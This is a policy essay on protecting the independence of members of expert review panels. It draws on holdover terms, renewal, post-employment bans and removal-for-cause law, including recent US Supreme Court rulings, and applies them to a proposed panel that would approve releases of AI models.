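A holdover member stays on after her term ends, until somebody replaces her. Most American commissions allow this because an empty seat can leave a body without a quorum. The holdover keeps her vote but loses most of her job security, since the appointing authority can replace her whenever it has a successor ready. In *Swan v. Clinton* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a president could remove a holdover member of the board that regulates credit unions without showing cause.

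One example is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that someone could turn into a weapon. In late 2011 it opposed publishing the full details of two experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It later reversed that advice, with a split vote on one of the two papers. Much like an AI release panel, its members were judging the release of something that nobody could recall afterwards.

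Under the April 2014 charter of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reprinted in a later board report, members served overlapping terms of up to four years and could stay on until a successor arrived. Eleven of the twenty-three voting members had served since the board began in 2005. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the board, had extended their terms several times and had not called a meeting since November 2012.

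On 13 July 2014 the board's executive director, Mary Groesch, told eleven members by email that officials had approved their replacements, "and thus your service on the board is ending". Two of them told Reuters reporters Begley and Morgan that they had received no warning. The email came two days after officials released details of how CDC scientists had mishandled anthrax, and three days before a scheduled congressional hearing on the agency's safety failures. Michael Imperiale, one of the eleven, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory".

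The members disagreed about the motive. The NIH called the change routine rotation. In CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, Paul Keim, a departing member and former chair, accepted that explanation: "They did not target us for our views." David Relman had "some suspicion" that members' positions had influenced the decision, but no objective evidence. Richard Ebright, a biologist who was not on the board, told Lincoln Daily News there could be "no serious doubt" that the aim was to end the review of experiments that make dangerous pathogens more dangerous. Later events count against Ebright's theory. In October 2014 the White House began a review of those experiments and made the reconstituted board its official adviser, although the uproar over the laboratory accidents may have forced it to act.

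Whatever its motive, the NIH could remove the members without alleging misconduct or holding a hearing, and it could choose the date. The extensions had also undone the staggering of terms. A board of twenty-three with four-year terms should replace about six members a year, and Keim said that a few would normally have rotated off each year. Because officials had extended the terms, they could dismiss nearly half the board in one email, including virtually everyone who had worked on the bird flu papers.

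An authority that can keep holdover members indefinitely has little reason to fill seats on time. It can keep members it favors for years and replace others at short notice. A statute could limit this by ending every holdover period after, say, six months and allowing earlier replacement only on a date fixed in advance. Seats might then be left empty, so the panel would need substitutes.

The biosecurity board's 2024 charter, posted on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, still lets members stay until officials appoint a successor. The page lists five voting members for up to twenty-five seats. The board's tasks include advising on the risks of AI models for biology, including decisions about releasing them.

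### Renewal as delayed dismissal

Suppose a minister cannot dismiss Brandt, the virologist from the earlier example, without cause, but decides every June whose terms to renew. In March she votes against releasing a model he has praised. In June he appoints someone else, so she loses her seat three months after the vote. For-cause protection does not help her, because he needs no grounds for declining to renew a term, and there is no dismissal for a court to review.

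Robert Watson, chief scientist at the World Bank, lost his post as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, this way in 2002, after five years. In February 2001 Randy Randol, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil, faxed the White House a memo complaining about Clinton-era officials with "aggressive agendas". Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team* reproduces it. According to The New York Times, the memo included the question, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

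The United States did not replace Watson then. His term ended in April 2002, and on 2 April the State Department endorsed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (2002). European governments nominated Watson. Delegates at the Geneva session voted by secret ballot, giving Pachauri 76 votes, Watson 49 and a third candidate, José Goldemberg, 7, according to the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003).

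It is unclear how much the memo mattered. ExxonMobil told BBC News that no employee had written it, that the company had only passed it on, and that it took no position on who should be chair. The United States had one vote, and many developing countries had their own reasons for wanting the first chair from a developing country. Still, delegates told Physics Today (*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel*, 2002) that the most important American motive was to reduce the IPCC's influence in US politics, which an American chair would have strengthened. Pachauri was well qualified, as several of Watson's admirers said. A government that wants to remove an expert can often find a respectable replacement, which makes it hard to prove that the removal was a punishment.

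Six days later in the House of Lords, Lord Razzall asked about Watson's "dismissal", and Lord Whitty replied for the British government, which had supported Watson, that he "was not re-elected" (Hansard, 2002). Whitty's description was accurate, although losing the election ended Watson's time in the job just as a dismissal would have.

Delegates at the same session complained that the election rules were unclear, and some asked whether there should be term limits. The panel made decisions about its leaders' terms in 2011 (IPCC, 2012). Under its current rules, a chair serves one term and may stand for a second only if the member governments allow it in that case, so a chair who wants a second term still has a reason to please them (IPCC, 2023).

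The European Court of Human Rights offers better evidence than one election of how members behave while they hope for renewal. Its judges had six-year renewable terms until 2010, when single nine-year terms replaced them. Each judge sits on cases against the country that nominated her, which makes favoritism easy to look for. A judge may side with her government because she wants another term, or because the government picked someone who already agreed with it. Stiansen (2021), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, separated these explanations by using the fact that the reform applied at once to sitting judges, whose governments had chosen them under the old rules. Judges favored their own states significantly less once they could not seek reappointment. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, likewise found that judges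 on single terms wrote more opinions criticizing the states that had appointed them and fewer defending them.

Renewable terms are still common. *Holding Judges to Account*, by Hermansen and Naurin, cites a 2014 count in which seventeen of twenty-four active international courts had them. *Shaping the Bench* (2025) examined every possible reappointment to the Court of Justice of the European Union and found that governments dropped some judges for their ideology, even though the judges vote in secret. But governments reappointed most judges, because they also want judges with influence over the law, and they learn who has influence from the posts that judges' colleagues give them. On this account, renewal partly rewards work that other judges consider good, which is an argument for renewable terms.

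Renewable terms have a real advantage, since a release panel might want a way to replace a member who never reads the test results. The high rate of reappointment is less reassuring, because judges who have adjusted to their governments' wishes would also keep their seats. If governments can identify unwelcome judges even when votes are secret, they could surely identify unwelcome members of a five-person panel who publish their reasons.

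### Automatic renewal and single terms

Under automatic renewal, a member continues unless somebody acts to stop her, so the minister cannot end her service by doing nothing. If the law also requires him to justify refusing a second five-year term with reasons from a short list, refusal becomes about as hard as dismissal, and she in effect has a ten-year term with a check in the middle.

Renewal protects members much less when it is automatic only by custom. The presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks serve five-year terms that expire together in February of years ending in one or six. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could replace any of them then but never has, according to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next*. In December 2025, with the next expiry two months away and Trump pressing for control of the board, the governors unanimously approved the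 reappointments. Ma (2025), in *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*, described the vote as a way to forestall a shake-up. The governors followed the custom, but their hurry suggests that people inside the system doubted whether a different board would.

A single non-renewable term removes the problem, because the minister has no reappointment to offer Brandt or refuse her. The usual objection is that the panel loses her just when she has become good at the work. Long terms reduce that loss, and staggered terms leave experienced colleagues on the panel when she goes.

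In AI, the opposite worry, that long terms leave reviewers with outdated knowledge, may be more serious. A reviewer who began a nine-year term in December 2017 would be leaving now, and her appointment would predate the first of OpenAI's GPT models. She might have kept up with the field, but nobody could have required her to. Shorter single terms would bring in fresher knowledge, but they would also let each government appoint more of the panel. With six-year terms, as calculated above, a four-year government fills six of nine seats. Dividing the power to appoint avoids this problem. If the minister controls only four of the nine seats, he cannot appoint a majority however short the terms are, provided that the other appointing authorities do not answer to him.

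### The next job

A member who cannot be reappointed has to think about what she will do afterwards. In *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014), the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) warned that single terms might not have ended governments' leverage over the court's judges, because some leave before retirement age and have struggled to find suitable work. It proposed better pension arrangements and help from member states in finding jobs. Such help could increase that leverage if the state that finds the job is one the judge has ruled on. According to Agence Europe's *PACE calls for increased independence for ECHR judges*, former judges have become government advisers and even ministers.

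An AI reviewer's most likely next employer is a developer, so a release panel needs a limit on later employment. The Federal Reserve's limit is a useful model, except for one exemption. Governors may not work for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System while in office or for two years afterwards, but the two-year ban does not apply to a governor who has served the full term for which she was appointed. The exemption discourages early departures, which the formula shows is worth doing, but it also lets a governor join a bank the day her term ends, which gives her a reason to please banks in her last months. Because a release panel's approvals cannot be undone, its ban should apply to everyone who leaves.

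It should also cover jobs with the applicant's competitors and with chipmakers, since they too have a stake in her rulings. Consulting fees, shares and research grants can reward her just as a salary can. A government post can also be a reward, since a minister who cannot reappoint her may still be able to make her an ambassador.

A two-year ban on working for developers after leaving the panel could set back an engineer's career, because skills in the field date quickly, and it would deter some of the best candidates. The panel could keep paying former members their full salaries during the ban. With nine seats and staggered nine-year terms, one member leaves each year, so the panel would be paying about two former members at any time. This would add roughly 22 per cent to the bill for members' salaries, which is small compared with what a developer could offer. Even then, a member in her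 final year could look forward to a developer's offer once the ban ends.

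## Removal for cause: grounds, procedure and remedy

A long single term protects a panel member only if nobody can cut it short. For-cause protection is meant to prevent that, but a law that only requires "cause" leaves open who brings a charge, who decides whether it is true and serious enough, and whether a member who wins her case gets a useful remedy. A minister who wants to remove her will look for the steps he controls.

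| Part of the clause | Easy to abuse | Harder to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | "Cause", undefined | A short list of specific failings |
| Who brings the charge | The minister alone | Any of several named bodies |
| Who decides | Whoever brought the charge | A tribunal independent of the accuser |
| Standard of proof | The minister's belief | Evidence that the tribunal can examine |
| Notice and hearing | A letter announcing the result | Written charges, the evidence and time to reply |
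| Suspension | Open-ended and renewable | Brief, and only with the tribunal's consent |
| Remedy | Back pay | The member keeps or regains her seat |

### How far the grounds stretch

The usual American formula, "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", no longer protects FTC commissioners, but it is still an obvious model for a release panel. Its meaning is unsettled. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) notes that neither Congress nor the courts had defined the three grounds. The paper reads them narrowly, taking inefficiency to mean waste and ineptitude, and neglect and malfeasance to mean failures to carry out official duties faithfully. Some supporters of presidential power think the formula also covers officials who ignore the president's instructions. If they are right, the formula would give almost no protection, because a president could order a commissioner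 to approve something and dismiss her for refusing.

Even on the narrow reading, an accuser can describe ordinary events as one of the three failings. Suppose Brandt, the virologist from the earlier examples, shows a journalist a test report on a model under review. If the report describes how the model helped a tester design a pathogen, the leak is dangerous and can fairly be called malfeasance. If it shows only that the developer skipped a test, the leak just embarrasses the developer. Both leaks break the confidentiality rule, so the minister can call either one malfeasance. If the developer decides which documents are confidential, it also helps decide which disclosures can get Brandt removed.

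A missed deadline could count as neglect or inefficiency. A panel with sixty days to rule might take eighty because Brandt asked for more biological tests, or because she had not opened the file. Republicans made a complaint of this kind about Hanson, the nuclear commissioner whom Trump fired. An old Hungarian law, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), set much narrower grounds, letting parliament remove a commissioner for inactivity only if he had failed to do his job for more than ninety days through his own fault.

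David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, lost his post as chair of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs for publicly criticizing the government. The council advises ministers on how strictly to control each drug. In 2008 it recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the least strict of three classes, but the government moved the drug to class B. Nutt criticized that decision in a lecture in July 2009 and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. A research center published the lecture at the end of October, and the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him almost at once.

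Johnson said he dismissed Nutt because nobody could advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt said he had been discussing scientific evidence. Both accounts were partly right, since the lecture presented evidence about harm but also attacked a decision that ministers were entitled to make. The act that created the council did not limit the home secretary's reasons for dismissing its chair, so no court had to decide which account was correct. Five other members resigned within a fortnight.

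In March 2010 the government published its Principles of Scientific Advice to Government. They allow advisers to publish their research and to tell the public what they have advised, even when it conflicts with government policy, and they rule out political interference with advisers' work. In return, advisers should respect ministers' right to decide, and neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. Johnson could have argued that Nutt's lecture undermined that trust. The principles would have made Nutt's dismissal more embarrassing but not unlawful, because they left ministers with the power to dismiss advisers. They also gave a dismissed adviser no tribunal to appeal to.

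Laura Codruța Kövesi, Romania's chief anti-corruption prosecutor, had stronger legal protection. Romania's president dismissed her in 2018 after she publicly criticized changes to the laws on the judiciary. In *Kövesi v. Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated her freedom of expression and her right to have a court examine the dismissal.

If Brandt tells a conference that a company's biological tests are poor while its application is pending, she has arguably prejudged the application and should recuse herself, but she should not lose her seat. A statute could make public criticism a possible ground for recusal but never for dismissal.

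Old allegations are useful to an accuser because few people have a spotless past. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud from before she joined the board. Cook called it "a manufactured pretext", according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. That test would rule out removal over a parking fine, but it would give less protection to a reviewer with an old tax dispute, since a minister could plausibly say that people whom companies may try to bribe need a clean financial record.

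### When the accuser also decides

Precise grounds help only if the person applying them is fair. If the minister who wants Brandt gone also decides whether she neglected her duties, she has to defend herself before someone who has already made up his mind. Notice and a hearing still help, because they make the minister set out his evidence, which a court can check later. Cook won the right to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, but Trump would still make the decision before any court reviewed it.

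Historically, nearly all American courts treated removing an officer for cause during a fixed term as an adjudicatory act, closer to judging a case than to managing staff, according to later research by Manners and Menand summarized in Legal History Blog's *Manners and Menand on the Removal Power* (2026). On that view, it is odd for the person who brings the charge to also decide it.

The European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask for the dismissal of the EU's data protection supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, but only the Court of Justice can order it. The court can do so only if the supervisor has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. A release panel could use the same arrangement, so that ministers and developers could complain about a member but would have to convince judges that the member should be removed.

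Requiring a large parliamentary majority for removal is a weaker safeguard, because one party may have that majority. That party may also find a way to end a member's term without accusing her of anything.

### Ending a term by reorganisation

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008, with a six-year term. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote, and only for a conflict of interest, long incapacity or a few serious failings. He conducted prominent investigations into the government's handling of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA*.

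Parliament never charged him with any of the listed failings. The governing alliance, which had held two-thirds of the seats since 2010, replaced his office with a new authority. A transitional provision of the new constitution ended his term on 31 December 2011, thirty-three months early. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the authority for nine years.

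The European Commission took Hungary to court. Hungary argued that EU law protected the authority's freedom to do its work, not any particular person's right to lead it. It added that states may redesign their institutions, and that Jóri had said he did not want the new post. In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that states may redesign their supervisory authorities, but held that Hungary should have let Jóri finish his term because the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one.

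The judges reasoned that a supervisor who could lose his post through a reorganisation might show "prior compliance" with the government, which is the anticipation effect described earlier. They treated this risk as enough, so the Commission did not have to show that Jóri had softened any decision.

Hungary also made the shrewder argument that if fear of losing a post compromises a supervisor's independence, hope of a second term does too, so EU law would have to forbid reappointment as well. The court did not answer this, and the EU's own supervisor, whom it cited as an example of proper protection, could be reappointed.

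The Commission could win because an EU directive required "complete independence", and a member state cannot cite its own constitution to justify breaking EU law. Members of a release panel created by an ordinary national statute might have no higher law to rely on if the next parliament reorganised the panel.

### Suspension and the standard of proof

Suspensions are harder to judge because they are sometimes necessary. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank. It then released him but barred him from doing his job or leaving the country without permission. As governor, he also sat on the council that sets interest rates for the euro area. Under EU law, Latvia could relieve him of office only if he no longer met the conditions for the job or had committed serious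 misconduct.

Latvia said it had only suspended him. The EU court held in February 2019 that even a temporary ban counted as relieving him of office. *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020) explains that a state could otherwise avoid review by issuing one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last twenty-two months, until roughly the end of his term.

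The judges accepted that investigators may need to keep a governor away from his office so that he cannot obstruct them. Latvia did not need a conviction to do this, but it did need "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, according to the court's press release, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). Latvia offered no such evidence in its written case, and the judges found nothing to support the accusations in the forty-four documents it submitted after the hearing. They annulled the ban, and Rimšēvičs returned to voting on euro-area policy.

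A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison (The Baltic Times, *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president*, 2023). An appeal court upheld his conviction and sentence on 1 September 2026 (Daily Baltic, *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case*, 2026). He denies the charges. The EU judges' earlier ruling had let him return to setting interest rates. The convictions do not show that the judges were wrong, since they could rule only on the evidence Latvia gave them.

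More than eight years passed between the arrest and the appeal ruling. A clause that required a final criminal conviction before removal, as Hungary's old law did for criminal offences, would therefore be nearly useless against a corrupt member with a six-year term.

The proof required should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let H be the harm of acting against an honest member, and C the harm of leaving a corrupt one in place. Acting does less harm on average only if the probability of guilt is above H / (H + C). Dismissing an honest member also frightens her colleagues, so H is large. If it is three times C, the threshold is 75 per cent. Suspending her for two weeks does much less harm, but letting a corrupt member vote on an irreversible release is just as harmful as before. If H is then a third of C, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A short suspension can therefore reasonably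 rest on weaker evidence than a dismissal, provided nobody can keep renewing it.

It also matters who votes in the suspended member's place. While Rimšēvičs's case was pending, the EU court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let him name an alternate for the euro-area council. A minister gains much less from suspending a critic if he cannot choose her substitute. But a corrupt member might choose a friend, so a release panel would do better to draw the substitute at random from a list agreed in advance.

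### Back pay or the seat

If Brandt sues over a wrongful dismissal and wins, back pay covers her loss but doesn't repair the harm to the panel. Suppose the panel was about to refuse a release by three votes to two, with Brandt in the majority. The minister replaces her, the new member votes to approve, and the weights are public long before the court rules. Back pay also costs the government little. If her post pays $200,000 a year and the case takes two years, the government owes her $400,000. Nutt's post was unpaid, so he would have had no back pay to claim.

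Reinstatement at least gives a wrongly removed panel member a vote in later cases, but it has to come quickly. When the EU court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by removing Jóri, he had less than six months of his term left. The court let Hungary decide how to comply. Privacy Laws & Business argued that the ruling implied he should return, but Hungary compensated him and left his replacement, Péterfalvi, in office. Hungary had told the court that removing Péterfalvi early would violate the new authority's independence. A government can use the replacement's protected term as a reason not to restore the person it wrongly removed.

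Rimšēvičs got a stronger remedy. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had recommended another declaration, but the judges annulled the ban itself, so he did not have to wait for Latvia to lift it. They relied on a treaty provision specific to central bank governors, and Smits doubts that they will annul other kinds of national measures.

The best remedy is to keep the member in her seat while the case continues, as the U.S. Supreme Court allowed for Cook. If that is impossible, a law could freeze any release ruling that depends on the disputed seat until a tribunal decides who holds it. The freeze would need a limit, perhaps thirty days, because opponents of a release could otherwise delay it by bringing a weak charge against a member.

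### Members who ought to go

For-cause protection can also shelter a reviewer who is lazy, out of date or quietly loyal to a former employer but has done nothing that counts as grounds for removal. On a small panel, she can do a lot of damage. Suppose the other four members of a five-member panel vote independently and are each as likely to approve as to refuse. They will split evenly on 37.5 per cent of rulings, and her vote will decide those. Real colleagues agree more often, so she would decide fewer rulings, but a bad vote matters most in close cases.

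A fixed term limits how long a bad appointee can do harm, but a member who proves unsuitable in the second year of a nine-year term still has about seven years left. The long terms that keep one government from filling a majority of seats therefore also prolong the harm from each bad appointment.

An independent tribunal can deal with clear failures sooner. If a member misses half the hearings or hides a payment, her colleagues can report her without letting the minister decide whether she stays. The tribunal can do much less about capture, where a member serves a developer's interests without breaking any rule. If it dismissed a member because her votes always favored one developer, the others would have to worry about how their own voting records looked.

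Recusal can deal with a member who is too close to one company, but it would leave a member who favors release in general in place until her term ended. Developers could also misuse recusal by demanding that their strictest reviewer sit out each of their applications, much as a government might impose one temporary ban after another. The tribunal should therefore settle disputed requests, and should not disqualify a reviewer merely because she has ruled against the same company before.

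## What United States law still allows after Trump v. Slaughter

Precise grounds for removal and a fair tribunal protect a panel member only if courts enforce them, and American courts will no longer do that for most senior federal officials. The Supreme Court reached this position over a century, through cases about a postmaster, a trade commissioner, a prosecutor, an accounting board and a consumer agency.

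### From a postmaster to a consumer agency

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, contains no rule on who may dismiss them. President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the Senate a role in such removals. Chief Justice William Howard Taft also wrote more broadly that a president must be able to remove the people who execute the laws for him. Judges have disagreed ever since about how much of this broader reasoning was binding.

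Nine years later the Court ruled the other way. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for his lost pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously upheld the FTC's for-cause protection. They reasoned that the agency exercised no executive power. They called its work "quasi-legislative" when it helped Congress by investigating industries and filling in the details of a broad statute, and "quasi-judicial" when it helped the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

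*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. The Court upheld that limit seven to one. It admitted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least in part, and asked instead whether the limit stopped the president from doing his constitutional job. The counsel's status as an "inferior officer" (roughly, an official with a superior below the president) helped justify the limit. A "principal officer", such as a cabinet secretary or an FTC commissioner, has no superior except the president.

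In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court objected to two layers of protection against removal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss members of the accounting board only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The president therefore could not fire board members directly or fire commissioners for refusing to do it.

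In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down the removal protection for the agency's single director. It described removal at will as the general rule, with two exceptions. Congress could still protect multimember expert bodies without substantial executive power, and inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. A year later the Court applied the same reasoning to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, according to a memo on the 2026 cases by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

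### The ruling against Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter sued to get her FTC seat back. The trial judge ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same clause of the same statute. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September 2025, which kept her out of office while it considered her case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her, 6–3.

The Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will because they exercise executive power, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He pointed out that the FTC writes binding rules for businesses, hears cases against them in-house and issues orders backed by penalties, and sues them in federal court.

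Slaughter had proposed that courts accept any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts thought this test would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that Congress had been free to try this for ninety years and had not done so.

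Roberts left open whether Congress may give removal protections to members of a body it creates that has no executive power, or whose functions have a long history outside the executive branch. He also declined to rule on the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the opinion except for the part that allows for these possible exceptions.

Lower-ranking officials' protection from removal is also uncertain. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, treats the law as clear for principal officers but expects new arguments about inferior officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and that it made no exception for civil service protections. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that a 2026 regulation had already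 moved tens of thousands of positions outside the usual protections. This matters for a release panel because its engineers would be civil servants, so an administration could dismiss the people who run the tests even if it left the panel's members in place.

Sotomayor objected more broadly that the majority had discarded a settled practice. Congress first gave a commission this kind of protection in 1887, when it began to regulate the railroads, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted similar laws. She also argued that other safeguards are much weaker without for-cause protection. For example, a president can get around a limit on his party's seats by firing everyone from the other party. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

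### Does accountability require dismissal at will?

Roberts begins with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president instead of a council. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with their councils' consent, and they wanted one person in charge. Sotomayor accepts that there is only one president but denies that this settles who may fire his officials. Alexander Hamilton, a leading advocate of a single executive, wrote during the ratification debate that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts answers that Hamilton may have meant "replace" by "displace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was treating removal as part of the president's power.

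Roberts next claims that officials who enforce federal law use the president's power and have none of their own. Sotomayor objects in dissent that the FTC exists only because Congress created it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to establish offices by law, so she argues that Congress may also attach reasonable conditions to them.

Roberts then argues that if officials use the president's power, the president should answer to voters for what they do, so that people know whom to blame. Sotomayor agrees that this accountability is valuable but says the Constitution also makes room for stability and impartial administration. She quotes Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unchecked removal power would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president".

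Roberts argues that the president must be able to dismiss officials for any reason because otherwise they are not really his subordinates. Sotomayor lists the president's other means of control: he usually names a commission's chair, influences its budget and can dismiss members for neglect or malfeasance. The FTC's priorities did change from one administration to the next. Roberts counters that officials whom the president cannot control become more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent.

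Roberts's last step is that Congress cannot change the rule. He relies on the First Congress, which debated the wording of the laws creating the first departments in 1789 and chose language that assumed the president could remove department heads. Sotomayor reads that debate as being about whether the Senate had to agree to a removal. She notes that no version of the bill would have barred Congress from limiting the president's reasons for removing an official. Roberts considers the two questions "one and the same" because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution.

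The dissent has the stronger argument about 1789. It can quote Saikrishna Prakash, who concluded in 2006 that the First Congress had not endorsed the view that Congress was powerless to modify removal, and whose later work Roberts cites. The argument about voters is harder to dismiss, because people who thought a release panel was wrong would want an official they could vote out.

But dismissal at will can also hide who is responsible for a decision. When Brandt, the virologist in the earlier examples, lowered her risk estimate to keep her seat, the minister did nothing that voters could see. If the model later helped someone build a weapon, he could say that independent experts had approved it. Roberts's argument is much weaker when experts give way in advance than when a president openly overrules them.

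### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, by five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve Board while she challenged her dismissal. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The government did not dispute that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal. Thomas disputed it in dissent, and Roberts answered him to avoid leaving the central bank's status in doubt.

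Roberts relied on history to conclude that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the early national banks, even though it does far more than they did. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The president could appoint and remove only five of the twenty-five directors of its successor, founded in 1816. Hamilton had warned that suspicion of political manipulation would erode such a bank's credit.

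Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). It is hard to disagree with her, since suspicion of political interference can ruin confidence in a safety review as well as in a currency. But the exception depends on eighteenth-century precedent, however strong the present need for independence, and nothing like AI model review existed in 1791. Sotomayor listed even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that the Slaughter ruling is likely to change.

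The Federal Reserve's statute does not define "cause", so the Court also had to decide what it means. The government argued that cause covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that judges could not review the president's decision. Cook argued that it covers only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected both readings. A court has to ask whether the charge shows real unfitness or is just a way to get a "more congenial" replacement.

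Cook's right to answer the charge came from an old rule about officials with fixed terms and for-cause protection, and the exchange may take place entirely in writing. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true, or whether they would be serious enough to justify removal if they were. The allegations came from William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the president could dismiss at will because of the Court's 2021 ruling.

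### Experts whom a secretary can overrule

A year earlier, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court had considered a body much more like a release panel. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of sixteen volunteer experts who grade screening tests, drugs and other preventive care. Its members hold no full-time government post, but under the Affordable Care Act most private insurers must cover whatever the task force grades A or B, at no charge to the patient.

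Braidwood, a Texas company that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs, argued that such powerful people must be principal officers. If so, their appointments were invalid, because the president had not nominated them and the Senate had not confirmed them. The Court held, six to three, that they were inferior officers, whom the health secretary could lawfully appoint. Kavanaugh's main reasons were that the secretary can remove members at will and can review and block a recommendation before it takes effect.

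The statute requires the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Kavanaugh read this to mean that members can form their own judgement about the evidence, but the secretary still decides whether that judgement has legal effect. He did not read it as protection from dismissal. A law that only calls a release panel independent would therefore give Brandt little protection.

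Many health groups welcomed the ruling because it preserved free preventive care for millions of people. But the task force survived only because the health secretary, a political appointee, could control it. Less than two weeks later, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed its July meeting.

### A final say or a secure seat

Suppose Congress created a five-member release panel and banned developers from publishing the weights of powerful models without its approval. By refusing approval, the panel would apply a federal statute to a private company and forbid it to act. This closely resembles the FTC orders that Roberts classed as executive, so a court would probably class the panel's refusals as executive too. In a 2021 case about patent judges, the Supreme Court also held that officials exercise the power of principal officers when no superior can review their rulings. Brandt would then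 need Senate confirmation, and the president could dismiss her for voting against a release.

Congress could make the reviewers inferior officers by letting the commerce secretary reverse the panel's decisions. Rulings from 1886 and 1988 allow for-cause protection for some inferior officers, so the reviewers might keep their seats. But the secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could approve a release over their objections. The reviewers' protection from removal would also be uncertain, because deciding which models the public may have is hardly the limited, non-policymaking work that the Court described in *Seila Law*.

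A federal panel can therefore probably have the final say or secure members, but not both. Other designs avoid parts of the problem.

| Type of panel | Can it stop a release by itself? | Can the law protect its members from dismissal at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, with final decisions | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Federal, with decisions a secretary can reverse | Only if the secretary lets them stand | Perhaps, under older rulings |
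| Federal, advisory only | No | Probably, if it serves Congress; less clear inside a department |
| State | Yes, as far as state law reaches | In many states |
| Private | Only where the developer has agreed to it | Yes, by contract or trust |

Congress might try to avoid the choice by making the panel a specialised court, like the Tax Court, whose judges have fifteen-year terms and for-cause protection. Roberts left the status of such judges open, but he described the FTC's in-house hearings as executive, and Sotomayor could not see what would distinguish the two. The Constitution itself protects the tenure of ordinary federal judges. But if the government had to sue to stop each release, the president could allow a release by telling his lawyers not to sue.

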